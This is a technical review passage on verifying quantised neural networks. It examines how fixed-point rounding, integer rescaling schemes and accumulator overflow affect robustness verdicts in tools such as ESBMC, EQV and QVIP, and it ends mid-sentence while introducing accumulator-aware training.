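The experiments used a narrower interval, from −6 to 6, and rounded the input to one, two or three decimal places. Going from one decimal to two changed one of ESBMC's 156 verdicts, on a property of the vowel network, from a counterexample to safe. With the three-decimal table, many checks needed too much computation to finish, including all 62 that had found a counterexample at two decimals.

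The paper uses two decimals for its tables. Its counterexamples were replayed in a MATLAB version of the network without tables, and all were confirmed. This makes false alarms from the table unlikely, but the check cannot test a "safe" verdict, which has no counterexample to replay. The paper also says that ε should be much smaller than the step of the fixed-point format. QNNVerifier's ready-made tables guarantee only ε ≤ 0.002, which is about one step of a format with nine fractional bits, and the tool's own examples include 32-bit networks, whose steps can be much smaller.

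A check with such a table is bit-exact only if the device uses the same table. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) describes neural controllers that compute their final tanh with a lookup table, which a checker could copy exactly.

### Writing each neuron in bit-vectors

Giacobbe and colleagues do without the C program. Let F be the number of fractional bits, which is l in the format ⟨k,l⟩, and let w_j, x_j and b be the stored integers for the weights, inputs and bias. Each neuron then becomes three equations:

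s = Σ_j w_j x_j

t = b + (s >> F)

y = min(max(t, 0), 2^F · N)

The first equation adds the products. Each product has 2F fractional bits, so the second equation shifts the total right by F bits to return to the working format, then adds the bias. The third applies a ReLU capped at N, which was 7 in their experiments. This model rounds once per neuron, unlike the C code of Sena and colleagues.

The variables in the formula are wide enough that the sum cannot overflow. A product of two B-bit numbers needs up to 2B bits, and adding m products needs about log₂ m more. A sum of 784 products of 8-bit numbers therefore needs up to 26 bits.

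The symbol >> denotes an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down, although the paper's text describes rounding toward zero. With F = 1, for example, a sum of −1 represents −1/2 of a step. The shift turns this into −1, while rounding toward zero would give 0.

The two rounding rules differ only when the sum is negative and the shift drops a non-zero remainder. Even then, the ReLU outputs zero under both unless the bias is large enough to make the result positive. The solver models the shift, so the paper's verdicts apply to hardware that rounds down.

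The order of the additions strongly affects how long the solver takes. A device usually adds products one after another, so a formula that copies it is a chain in which each addition depends on the previous one. For 784 products, the chain is 783 additions deep. Giacobbe and colleagues instead repeatedly split the list in half, which gives a balanced tree only ten additions deep. The tree has as many additions as the chain and gives the same total because nothing overflows. The solver Boolector ran out of time on every network above six bits when the formula used the chain, but it could check networks of up to ten bits with the tree.

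Sena and colleagues reorder their sums in the same way. This is safe in fixed point as long as no addition saturates. They also apply the method to floating-point networks, where reordering can change the result.

In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) use the bit-vector translation to verify hardware designs. They train a small network to serve as evidence that a design meets its specification, quantise it, and have a solver check it together with the design. They quantise the network because the design is already in bit-vectors, and solvers often perform worse when one query mixes bit-vectors with real numbers. The quantised network in the formula is itself the evidence, so there is no gap between model and device.

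### A theory of fixed-point numbers

A bit-vector has no binary point, so whoever writes the formula has to track the scale and spell out each rounding and saturation by hand. The formula can then easily differ from the description beside it. Baranowski and colleagues therefore propose a separate SMT theory of fixed-point numbers. Each multiplication or division specifies a rounding mode (up or down) and an overflow mode (saturation or wrap-around), while addition specifies only the overflow mode. The theory defines every result in terms of exact fractions.

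The benefit of the theory is a shared definition of fixed-point arithmetic. Earlier tools each had their own, which made it hard to compare them or exchange test problems. The theory does not let solvers decide anything new, since every formula in it translates into bit-vectors. Baranowski and colleagues also wrote a second translation, into real numbers, and tested the two translations against each other on random formulas.

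The theory supports neither rounding to nearest, which is common in deployed networks, nor rounding toward zero. It also requires the operands and the result of an operation to share one format, so a plain multiplication rounds immediately. To round only once per neuron, the user has to convert the numbers to a wider format, multiply and add there, and convert the total back.

A case study used small networks trained in ⟨4,4⟩, including one that predicted students' mathematics scores. One formula contained two copies of this network, with the same values for every input except gender. The solver found a hypothetical student whose predicted score would be 11.5 points out of 100 lower if the student were female instead of male. It also showed that changing the gender could not move any student's predicted score by 11.75 points. Giacobbe and colleagues had asked the same question with bit-vectors,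 so the theory was not needed to answer it, but it made the arithmetic explicit.

### The integer arithmetic in common toolkits

All these models can give a network one uniform format. Sena and colleagues do so throughout, and Giacobbe and colleagues do so for everything except the inputs, which always have 8 bits. Common toolkits work differently. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, describe the scheme that TensorFlow Lite adopted. Each array of weights or intermediate values has its own scale S and zero point Z, and a stored integer q represents the real number

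r = S(q − Z).

The scale can be any positive number. The zero point is the integer that represents exactly 0. If the weights, inputs and outputs of a layer have the subscripts 1, 2 and 3, a neuron computes

q₃ = Z₃ + M · (b + Σ (q₁ − Z₁)(q₂ − Z₂)), where M = S₁S₂/S₃.

The weights and inputs are 8-bit integers, and the device adds their products in a 32-bit accumulator. The bias b is a 32-bit integer with scale S₁S₂, so the device can add it to the accumulator directly. The device then multiplies the total by M, adds Z₃, and saturates the result to the range from 0 to 255.

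M is usually a fraction, but the device computes only with integers. Jacob and colleagues write M as 2^(−n) · M₀, with M₀ between 0.5 and 1, and store the integer nearest to 2³¹ · M₀. The device multiplies the accumulator by this integer and keeps the high part of the product, rounded to nearest. It then shifts the result right by n bits and rounds again.

For example, let the scales be S₁ = 0.02, S₂ = 0.03 and S₃ = 0.008. Then M = 0.075, which is 0.6/2³. If the accumulator holds 166, the exact product with M is 12.45, which rounds to 12. The device first computes 166 × 0.6 = 99.6 and rounds it to 100. Dividing by 8 then gives 12.5, which rounds to 13, so rounding twice has changed the output by one.

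Other integer code rounds only the final result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) multiplies the total by an integer, divides by a power of two and then rounds, which would give 12 here.

### Why a proof may not carry over

The format ⟨k,l⟩ is the special case in which every scale is 2^(−l) and every zero point is 0. M is then 2^(−l), so rescaling is a bit shift. *ShiftQAT* (2026) describes an accelerator with a similar restriction, which can rescale each layer only by a power of two fixed in advance. A proof about a fixed-point model could carry over to such a chip if the model also used the chip's number formats and rounding.

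With arbitrary scales, even the weights differ from those in a fixed-point format. If the largest weight is 3.2, the 8-bit format ⟨3,5⟩ rounds it to 3.1875 and keeps a weight of 1 exact. An 8-bit format with a scale of 3.2/127 and a zero point of 0 keeps 3.2 exact but rounds a weight of 1 to 40 × 3.2/127, or about 1.008. The same reference network therefore yields two different quantised networks, and one may be robust around an input where the other is not.

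The rounding may differ even when the weights are identical. Giacobbe's formula rounds down, whereas Jacob and colleagues round to nearest, with ties rounded away from zero. A common shift instruction on ARM processors rounds ties upward instead, so −12/2³ = −1.5 becomes −1 rather than −2. Jacob and colleagues report that this upward bias caused a significant loss of accuracy, and they add a correction around the instruction.

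The arithmetic also varies between toolkits and processors. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) notes that TensorFlow Lite stores biases as 32-bit integers, while PyTorch keeps the biases of its quantised operators in floating point.

The scales also vary. According to the same paper, one scale may cover a whole array, a single channel or a block of consecutive integers. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that some x86 processors saturate intermediate results at 16 bits before they reach the 32-bit accumulator. The same model file can therefore compute different functions on different machines.

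Such differences rarely change a decision on ordinary inputs. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares image classifiers trained with simulated 8-bit rounding to the integer versions made from them. Of 964,920 matched predictions, 240 changed, all close to a decision boundary. A test set contains few inputs this close to a boundary, but a robustness proof has to cover every one in its region.

### Checkers that model scales and zero points

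Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, built a checker, EQV, for networks with scales and zero points. They argue that earlier exact methods handled only simplified schemes. EQV uses integer linear programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. If v is the exact rescaled value, the rounded output q has to satisfy

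v − 0.5 < q ≤ v + 0.5.

Further inequalities represent the saturation and the ReLU. The authors tested EQV on digit classifiers that they had quantised with PyTorch's default scheme.

They describe EQV as the first formal tool to capture precisely the scheme in PyTorch and TensorFlow. EQV is much closer to deployed arithmetic than a uniform fixed-point model, but "precisely" is too strong because it is not bit-exact for the integer code that Jacob and colleagues describe. EQV multiplies by the real number M and rounds once, so it gives 12 in the example above, where the device gives 13. It also breaks ties upward, so −1.5 becomes −1 instead of −2.

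| Model | Scale | Rounding in each neuron | Width of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sena and colleagues | one power of two | after every product | same as the working format |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | one power of two per network, apart from the 8-bit inputs | once, downward | wide enough never to overflow |
| Huang and colleagues | any positive number | once, to nearest | unlimited |
| Jacob and colleagues (deployed code) | any positive number | twice, to nearest | 32 bits |

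More recent work has not clearly closed this gap. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the error with zonotopes, geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. It defines quantisation with a scale and a zero point, but the quantised network it analyses scales its weights and biases by powers of two.

*ProCerDCL* (2026) tests the deployed code instead of modelling it. It samples altered inputs and runs them through 8-bit networks compiled with NVIDIA's TensorRT. It reached a conclusive verdict for 100 of 100 inputs in one setting and 99 of 100 in another. Because it runs the real arithmetic, it needs no assumptions about rounding. However, its guarantee is probabilistic, so it can miss a rare input that breaks the property.

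No published checker appears to model the integer multiplication and both roundings exactly for every input in a region. Bit-vectors can express these operations, and ESBMC could in principle check the integer C code. The likely obstacle is the added computation, since every neuron would need an extra multiplication with a result of up to 64 bits.

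## How rounding changes a network's decision

A rounding error changes a classifier's decision only if it changes which score is largest. If a property sets a limit on an output, the error matters only if it pushes the output past that limit. Each error is at first no larger than one step of the fixed-point format, but the network multiplies it by weights and adds it to other errors before the final comparison.

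### A fault that only the quantised network has

Sena and colleagues' two-input network from the first section computes f = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), and f must be at least 2.7. The table shows the errors from input to output at (0.749, 0.498) with six fractional bits. All rows except the last are in units of 1/64, the format's step size.

| | Exact | Inputs truncated | Inputs rounded to nearest |
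|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 47.936 | 47 | 48 |
| x₂ | 31.872 | 31 | 32 |
| ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 0.256 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂) | 175.424 | 171 | 176 |
| f | 175.68 | 172 | 176 |
| f as a decimal | 2.745 | 2.6875 | 2.75 |

The output must reach 2.7, or 172.8/64, and only the truncated version falls short. The paper gives the failing output as 2.6867, but every number in this format is a multiple of 1/64, so the intended value is probably 2.6875, or 172/64.

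Truncation lowers x₁ by 0.936 of a step and x₂ by 0.872. While both neurons are active, f equals 3x₁ + x₂, so the output falls by 3 × 0.936 + 0.872 = 3.68 steps. The exact output is only 2.88 steps above the limit, so the truncated output is below it.

The person writing the property can hide this fault by accident. The program stores the limit in the same format as the output, and if it truncates 2.7 as it truncated the inputs, the limit becomes 172 and the assertion passes because the output is also 172. Outputs are whole numbers of sixty-fourths, so "at least 172.8" means "at least 173", and the program should store 173. In general, the program must round lower limits up and upper limits down. Rounding to nearest also gives 173 here, but it would turn a limit of 2.695, or 172.48 sixty-fourths, into 172 and hide the same fault.

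### Why more bits need not be safer

Giacobbe and colleagues show that a property that holds at 8 bits may fail at 9, even though each extra fractional bit halves the largest possible rounding error. Their simplest example is the number 5/16. Rounded to nearest, with ties upward, it becomes 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. Suppose the value has to be at least 0.3. The exact value, 0.3125, meets this limit, as do 1/2 and 3/8, but 1/4 does not. The error with two bits is only a third as large as the error with one bit, but it lowers the value instead of raising it.

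Rounding two scores in the same way can make them equal but cannot reverse their order. The order can reverse only if the network calculates with numbers it has already rounded.

Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network in which this happens. Of its two output scores, the bottom one is the input and the top one comes from a fixed chain of calculations that starts from 1/2. One fractional bit is enough to represent every weight exactly, so all the errors come from truncating intermediate results.

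| Calculation | Three fractional bits | Two | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| multiply by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| multiply by 8 (top score) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With three bits, the network truncates nothing, so the top score of 3 is exact. With two bits, it truncates 3/8 to 1/4, and the final multiplication turns this error of 1/8 into an error of 1. With one bit, it already truncates 3/4 to 1/2. The subtraction turns that downward error into an upward one, so the top score is too high.

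Suppose the input is 3/2, the top class is correct, and an attacker may change the input by up to 1. The bottom score can then reach 5/2, which beats a top score of 2 but not 3 or 4, so the network is robust with one or three fractional bits and vulnerable with two. Now suppose the input is 9/2, the bottom class is correct, and the attacker may change the input by up to 2. The bottom score never falls below 5/2, so only the two-bit version is robust. Of the other two versions, only the one-bit version misclassifies an input of 7/2.

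A proof for one word length may therefore not hold for a longer or shorter one. Trained networks also have this problem. For some images, the paper's digit classifier is robust at 7 bits but vulnerable to attack at 9 and 10.

Longer words can still help on average. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used an exact checker based on integer linear programming on 12 digit classifiers with words of 4, 6, 8 or 10 bits. All 12 were between 96.8% and 97.6% accurate, but those with more bits were robust on more images overall. For one design, the average distance within which no attack existed was 5 grey levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. The checker finished only 59 of the 100 images at 4 bits and 68 at 6 bits within its time limit, so the two averages cover different images.

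Zhang and colleagues contrast this trend with the results of Giacobbe and colleagues, who quantised a single network after training. The two findings are compatible, because an average can rise while individual images switch back and forth. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate network for each word length, simulating rounding during training. Their networks differ in weights as well as rounding, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extra bits on one network.

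### Verdicts from 6 to 32 bits

Sena and colleagues checked the same properties at many word lengths on two small networks. The Iris network classifies a flower as one of three species from the length and width of its sepals and petals. It has seven hidden neurons with tanh activation. For each species, they found a central point by clustering and drew nine boxes around it, labelled R1 to R50, where the number gives the box's size as a percentage of each measurement's range. Each of the 27 boxes defines one property, which holds if the network assigns every point in the box to the right species.

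The Vocalic network takes a 5 × 5 greyscale image of a vowel and has two hidden layers, with ten and four sigmoid neurons. Each of the five vowels has five boxes, named L10 to L120 after their side length in grey levels, which makes 25 properties.

No neuron output exceeds 23.3 in magnitude in the Iris network or 53.9 in the Vocalic network. The authors therefore set minimums of six and seven integer bits, sign included, and tested every word length from those minimums up to 32 bits. The verdict changed with word length for ten of the Iris properties, while the other 17 were safe at every length tested. Because the boxes for a species share a centre, the largest safe box summarises the results for that species.

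| Word length in bits | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | R50 | R50 | R50 |
| 7 | R50 | R10 | R10 |
| 8 | R30 | R40 | R40 |
| 9 | R40 | R30 | R40 |
| 10 | R40 | R30 | R30 |
| 11 | R40 | R30 | R40 |
| 12 to 31 | R40 | R40 | R40 |
| 32 | R50 | R40 | R40 |

Versicolor R40, for example, is safe at 6 bits, unsafe at 7, safe at 8, unsafe from 9 to 11, and safe from 12 onwards.

The authors list 16 Vocalic properties whose outcome varied with word length. Nine varied only because ESBMC ran out of memory at some word lengths, and they were unsafe at all the others. The remaining seven switched between safe and unsafe.

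| Property | Safe at | Unsafe at | Out of memory at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, L20 | 7–13 | 14–16, 18, 19, 21–32 | 17, 20 |
| A, L40 | 7, 9 | 8, 10–16, 18, 20–32 | 17, 19 |
| I, L10 | 7–9 | 11–32 | 10 |
| I, L20 | 8 | 7, 9, 11–32 | 10 |
| O, L20 | 8 | 10, 12–32 | 7, 9, 11 |
| U, L20 | 7, 8, 10, 12–32 | 9, 11 | none |
| U, L40 | 7 | 8–32 | none |

Six of the seven are safe only at short word lengths, so this network seems to become less robust as its arithmetic becomes more precise. A likely reason is that a coarse format erases small changes to the image. With seven integer bits, a 10-bit word has steps of 1/8, or about 32 grey levels, so many changes of 10 or 20 grey levels disappear when the program converts the pixels. The counterexamples fit this explanation, since the altered pixels are easy to see in the 8-bit examples, while the 32-bit examples have faint noise spread over the whole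 image.

Some of the 8-bit verdicts may reflect overflow instead of rounding. When the authors discuss these images, they give ⟨4,4⟩ as an example of a coarse format, but by their own count the Vocalic network needs seven integer bits. If the 8-bit verdicts come from that format, overflow might explain why four properties (Setosa R40, Versicolor R40, A L40 and I L20) have a verdict at 8 bits that differs from the one they share at 7 and 9. Even without the 8-bit results, some verdicts switch more than once as the bit width increases. Virginica R40 is safe at 9 bits, unsafe at 10 and safe from 11, and U L20 is unsafe at 9, safe at 10, unsafe at 11 and safe from 12.

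Sena and colleagues explain that the network is barely robust on these properties, so any small change in the implementation can change the verdict. They point out that each property becomes less safe as its box grows, but this is true of any property, because a counterexample in a small box also lies in every larger box around the same centre. Better evidence is that, from 12 to 31 bits, the boundary between safe and unsafe verdicts lies between R40 and R50 for all three species, and that from 8 bits upwards only these two ever change verdict. R20 and R30 fail only at 7 bits, where the steps are very coarse.

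The authors suggest choosing a word length by testing a set of properties at several lengths and taking the shortest length after which the verdicts stop changing, but they left this to future work. *CEG4N* (2022) automates a similar search, but requires the quantised network to be equivalent to the original. It proposes the smallest bit widths consistent with the counterexamples found so far, checks that candidate, and tries again if the check produces a new counterexample. Because it checks each candidate, it doesn't have to assume that more bits are safer.

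### What "safe" means without fractional bits

At 6 bits, the Iris network has no fractional bits, and all 27 properties pass. Taken at face value, this makes the coarsest network the most robust. The authors attribute the result to the effects of computing with quantised values, without further explanation.

The passes are hard to reconcile with a working classifier. The inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where the only whole numbers are 0 and 1. If the program truncates, as in the two-input example, every measurement below 1 becomes 0. Almost all flowers then become the same all-zero input and get the same three scores. If two boxes both contain that input, the network cannot rank Setosa strictly first throughout one and Versicolor strictly first throughout the other.

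At least some of these passes must therefore have another cause. One possibility is that all three scores round to the same number and the check accepts ties. The classification assertion that Sena and colleagues print as an example is strict and would reject a tie, but Giacobbe and colleagues require only that no other score is larger, so a tie passes. Zhang and colleagues choose the first class with the highest score, so the result of a tie depends on the order of the classes. The handling of ties matters more at short word lengths, where ties are more common.

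Alternatively, the range assumptions from Frama-C may exclude every run of the 6-bit program, in which case the assertion passes automatically because no run can reach it. Or the program may round to nearest here, which would allow up to 16 different inputs. Small boxes for different species could then map to different inputs, but the largest boxes would probably still overlap.

The Vocalic network also has no fractional bits at a word length of 7 bits, yet it fails at least nine of its properties at that length, so coarse arithmetic does not always produce passes. In either network, a "safe" verdict at such a short word length may only mean that the format cannot represent the attack. The device would ignore such small changes, but also most of the differences between one flower and another. Sena and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the quantised networks. Such figures would help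 to distinguish a robust network from one that hardly responds to its input. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the inputs at 8 bits whatever the word length of the rest of the network.

### How large a gap rules out a flip

Whether rounding can flip a decision depends on how far apart the scores are. Let s_c be the winning score in the reference network and s_j the score of any other class. Suppose that quantisation changes the winning score by at most e_c and the other score by at most e_j. In the worst case the winner drops by e_c while its rival rises by e_j, so in the quantised network

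winner − rival ≥ (s_c − e_c) − (s_j + e_j) = (s_c − s_j) − (e_c + e_j).

Rounding cannot change the decision if the gap s_c − s_j is larger than e_c + e_j for every other class j. If all scores have the same error bound e, it is enough to check that the gap between the top two scores exceeds 2e. If the bounds differ, checking only the top two may not be enough, because a class in third place with a larger error bound could overtake both.

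Zhang and colleagues describe a small network whose exact scores are about 0.499 and 0.640. With four fractional bits, the scores become 8/16 and 10/16. These errors, about 0.001 and 0.015, are much smaller than the gap of 0.141 between the exact scores, so the second score is still higher.

The two-input network needs only one error bound, since its limit of 2.7 is fixed. If each input moves by up to one step, f changes by at most five steps, because the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ add up to 4 when both neurons are active and to 5 when only the second is. With six fractional bits, the exact output is 2.88 steps above the limit. This is less than five, so the condition cannot rule out a violation by truncation, and one does occur. With seven bits, the output is 5.76 steps above the limit, which is more than five, so truncation can no longer break the property at this input.

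Rounding to nearest halves the error bound to 2.5 steps, so six bits are enough to guarantee that the property holds. With five bits the distance is only 1.44 steps, so the condition fails, but the output is again 2.75 and the property still holds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because actual errors may be smaller than their bounds or may cancel.

The amount of cancellation that can be assumed in a proof depends on where the rounding errors arise. An error in an early layer affects both scores and may raise or lower them together. But the final layer computes each score as a separate sum, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) notes that the rounding errors of two separate sums need not cancel. Its bound therefore adds the absolute values of the two classes' weights instead of using the difference between the weights. To certify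 a whole neighbourhood, it also allows for two errors, one in the gap between the scores measured at the centre and one in the gap at any other point. The paper deals with floating-point networks, but a fixed-point proof that starts from a measured gap must make the same allowances.

If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, the top score alone can be enough to tell how much error the decision can tolerate. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) uses the fact that when the top probability p is above 0.5, no other can exceed 1 − p. The gap between the top two is then at least 2p − 1, so the decision cannot change if the error in each output is less than half of that, p − 0.5. If p is never below 0.6, for example, errors of less than 0.1 cannot change the decision.

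For a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, the condition can be written in terms of word lengths. *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) proves a theorem for inputs that lie outside the classifier's margin, meaning that their score is at least 1 away from the decision boundary. Rearranged, it guarantees the correct class if

√N · ‖w‖ · 2^(−B_X) + √N · ‖x‖ · 2^(−B_F) + 2^(−B_F) < 1.

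Here N is the number of inputs, ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weight and input vectors, and B_X and B_F are the numbers of input and weight bits. The three terms bound the errors from rounding the inputs, the weights and the bias. With N = 4, ‖w‖ = 2, ‖x‖ = 1 and 8-bit weights, the left side is about 1.01 for two-bit inputs and 0.51 for three-bit inputs, so three bits are enough.

Once this inequality holds, it also holds for every longer word, even though the verdicts may switch back and forth. The same reasoning applies to a deeper network as long as nothing overflows. Each extra fractional bit roughly halves the error bounds, while the gap in exact arithmetic stays the same. So unless the gap is zero, the decision on that input stops changing beyond some word length. For a box of inputs, the smallest gap in the box determines that length.

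This explains why the Iris verdicts settle at 12 bits, but it also casts doubt on the last row of the Iris table, where Setosa R50 is unsafe at every length from 8 to 31 bits and safe at 32. At that length, an extra bit changes a truncated number by at most 0.000000015, whereas the tanh table rounds its inputs to two decimal places. The property could in principle be close enough to the boundary between safe and unsafe for such a small change to matter, but a different number format or a fault in the tool is a more likely cause.

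The condition also suggests that networks with smaller quantisation errors should be more robust. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) compares 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a digit classifier on 30 images, with three neighbourhood sizes per image. The 8-bit network had smaller errors and was robust in more of the 90 cases. The 4-bit network's errors grew and its robustness fell as the neighbourhoods became larger. The authors only suspect a link, and two networks are too few to establish one.

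For classification, their tool bounds only the error in the score of the class that the reference network predicts. This bound can't rule out a changed decision, because another class's score may rise. Their general definition covers all outputs, so it can be used in the condition above. Computing such bounds for a whole network is a separate problem.

A designer can also try to widen the gap. Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, changed the training objective to push the winning score further above the others, aiming to protect quantised networks against random bit flips in memory. Accuracy improved by up to 15% when 1% of the bits were wrong. They argue that a wide gap also protects against other disturbances, including quantisation noise, though their main results concern bit flips. The gap has to grow relative to the error. Doubling all the weights in the final layer, for example, doubles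 the gap between the scores but also doubles every error that arrives from earlier layers.

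## When a network's sums overflow

Checks of digital filters and controllers look for overflow, but checks of neural networks usually rule it out before the search begins by allowing enough bits for the largest possible sum. This is reasonable for most networks with 32-bit accumulators, but not for networks with narrower accumulators.

### Choosing the range in advance

Giacobbe and colleagues prevent overflow in their formula by making its variables wide enough to hold any sum, such as 26 bits for a sum of 784 products of 8-bit numbers. A proof about the formula therefore assumes that the device's accumulator is also wide enough.

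Sena and colleagues choose a number format that prevents overflow, because they want rounding to be the only source of error. They scale all inputs to lie between 0 and 1, so a neuron's weighted sum, excluding the bias, cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of its weights. They then choose enough integer bits to represent the largest value any neuron could reach, which gave six for the Iris network and seven for the Vocalic network. The same calculation works in later layers because sigmoid and tanh outputs never exceed 1 in magnitude.

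ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so the ranges can grow from layer to layer. This is probably why the experiments on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 ReLU networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, need 28 integer bits. Their 32-bit words leave only four bits for the fraction, which gives steps of 1/16. If the networks' inputs lie between 0 and 1, each can take only 17 values. The experiments verified one property on all 45 networks in this format, but the arithmetic is much coarser than "32 bits" suggests. A device with a separate wide accumulator could avoid overflow without giving up so much precision.

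The calculation should use the rounded weights. At 7 bits, the Vocalic network has no fractional bits, so its weights are whole numbers. Rounding down can increase the magnitude of a negative weight by almost 1, and each neuron in the first layer has 25 weights. If the neuron with the largest possible value, 53.9, is in that layer, its rounded weights could in principle add up to more than 64, the limit of the format.

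### Did overflow change the 8-bit verdicts?

Sena and colleagues may have used ⟨4,4⟩ for their 8-bit runs, although the Vocalic network needs seven integer bits. ⟨4,4⟩ covers only −8 to 7.9375. Their arithmetic wraps around, so a sum of 10 would become −6. That single overflow could change a sigmoid neuron's output from almost 1 to almost 0.

The published verdicts allow a partial test. Two formats with the same number of fractional bits round values the same way, so they give the same results unless one of them overflows. If the 8-bit runs used ⟨4,4⟩ without overflow, their verdicts should match those of the 10-bit Iris network in ⟨6,4⟩ and the 11-bit Vocalic network in ⟨7,4⟩, but six of them differ.

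| Property | Verdict at 8 bits | Verdict with four fractional bits and the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, Setosa R40 | unsafe | safe |
| Iris, Versicolor R40 | safe | unsafe |
| Iris, Virginica R40 | safe | unsafe |
| Vocalic, I L10 | safe | unsafe |
| Vocalic, I L20 | safe | unsafe |
| Vocalic, U L20 | safe | unsafe |

If the 8-bit runs used ⟨4,4⟩, rounding cannot explain these differences, and overflow is the most likely cause. If they used ⟨6,2⟩ and ⟨7,1⟩, the rounding differs and could explain all six. The paper also mentions ⟨8,8⟩ for 16 bits and ⟨16,16⟩ for 32, so it may split all three word lengths evenly between integer and fractional bits.

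Setosa R50 is unsafe from 8 to 31 bits but safe at 32, and an even split between integer and fractional bits would not explain the change. The format ⟨16,16⟩ has as many fractional bits as the 22-bit format ⟨6,16⟩, so the two verdicts should agree if six integer bits are enough to avoid overflow. The overflow assertions from the controller work would have shown whether any sum left its range.

### How many products fit in an accumulator

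An unsigned 8-bit input is at most 255 and a signed 8-bit weight is usually at most 127 in magnitude, so their product is at most 32,385 in magnitude. A signed 16-bit register holds numbers up to 32,767, so it can hold any one such product but can overflow when two are added. A signed 32-bit register can hold the sum of any 66,311 of these products, and few neurons have that many inputs.

Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, makes the same calculation for large language models with signed 8-bit inputs. The largest product is 128 × 127 = 16,256, so a 32-bit accumulator can add up to 132,104 products without overflowing. The longest sum in the layers that Chen recorded had 12,288 products, which would reach less than a tenth of the accumulator's maximum even in the worst case. To check whether a set of tests would detect an overflow, Chen had to cause one by artificially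 lengthening the sums.

A lower limit applies if the device then converts the total to 32-bit floating point, as it does in these models. That format represents every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴, and the sum of as few as 1,033 products of the largest size exceeds this. The total can therefore fit in the accumulator and still lose its lowest bits in the conversion.

An overflow check will therefore find almost no overflows in ordinary 32-bit inference. But narrower accumulators, which overflow more easily, can make inference faster. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Neural Network Inference by Overflow Aware Quantization*, point out that a 128-bit processor register holds four 32-bit sums or eight 16-bit ones, so halving the width doubles the number of multiplications and additions per instruction. Their 16-bit version ran about twice as fast as TensorFlow Lite on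 two low-cost processors.

Narrow accumulators also save power, especially when the weights and inputs have very few bits. In *Accumulator-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Large Language Models*, Colbert, Franco and colleagues (2024) cite a circuit that multiplies 3-bit by 1-bit numbers and uses nearly 75% of its power for 32-bit accumulation. In their own simulations, additions use more power than multiplications when the operands have fewer than about four bits.

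A device with 32-bit accumulators may still hold intermediate results in a narrower register. Some x86 processors saturate these results at 16 bits, and the sum of two large products is enough to exceed that limit.

### The same bound for filters and neurons

A simple formula limits the output of a stable filter. Abreu and colleagues use it to choose the number of integer bits:

|y(n)| ≤ x_max · Σ_k |h_k|

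Here x_max is the largest input magnitude, and the h_k are the filter's impulse response, meaning its successive outputs when the input is 1 once and 0 afterwards. For the filter y(n) = 0.5·y(n−1) + x(n), they are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. The corresponding bound for a neuron's weighted sum is

|Σ_i w_i x_i| ≤ x_max · Σ_i |w_i|.

The same reasoning applies in both cases because a filter without feedback computes the same kind of sum as a neuron does before it adds the bias and applies the activation function. No term can be larger than x_max times its coefficient, and the worst case occurs when all the terms have the same sign.

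The neuron's bound is more useful than the filter's because it holds exactly for the deployed arithmetic. If the device adds integer products without rounding them first, the engineer only has to add up the stored weights to compute it. The filter's bound assumes exact arithmetic, but a real filter rounds its outputs and feeds the errors back. It also limits only the output, while Abreu and colleagues check every partial sum. Their results show what both the bound and the solver can miss.

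| Filter | Output bound | Largest value in the format | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, low-pass | 1.92 | 1.969 | overflow within 6 steps |
| 8, band-stop | 1.991 | 1.996 | overflow within 6 steps |
| 5, low-pass, no feedback | 1.93 | 1.984 | out of time |
| 10, high-pass | 2.007 | 1.984 | no overflow within 10 steps |
| 12, high-pass | 5.39 | just under 4 | no overflow within 14 steps |

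Filters 2 and 8 satisfy the bound but overflow anyway, so the solver found faults that the formula could not predict. The formula is more informative for filter 12, where a long enough input brings the output close to 5.39 in exact arithmetic, well above the format's limit of 4. The filter will almost certainly overflow eventually, and the solver's result only means that 14 steps were too few. Abreu and colleagues nevertheless say this result shows that the filter does not overflow.

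Filter 5 is the closest to a neuron, with 31 coefficients and no feedback. The solver ran for an hour without finding an answer, but adding the absolute values of the 31 stored coefficients would show whether the filter's sum can overflow. The inputs are at most 1 in magnitude, so no product can be larger in magnitude than its coefficient, even after rounding. If the total fits the format, no partial sum can overflow. If it does not fit, setting every input to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its coefficient causes an overflow.

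### Training weights to fit the accumulator

The neuron bound can also serve as a design rule. Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig (2023), in *A2Q*, train networks whose weights are small enough for a chosen accumulator. A2Q stands for accumulator-aware quantisation. For a signed accumulator with P bits and unsigned inputs with N bits, the integer weights of each neuron must satisfy

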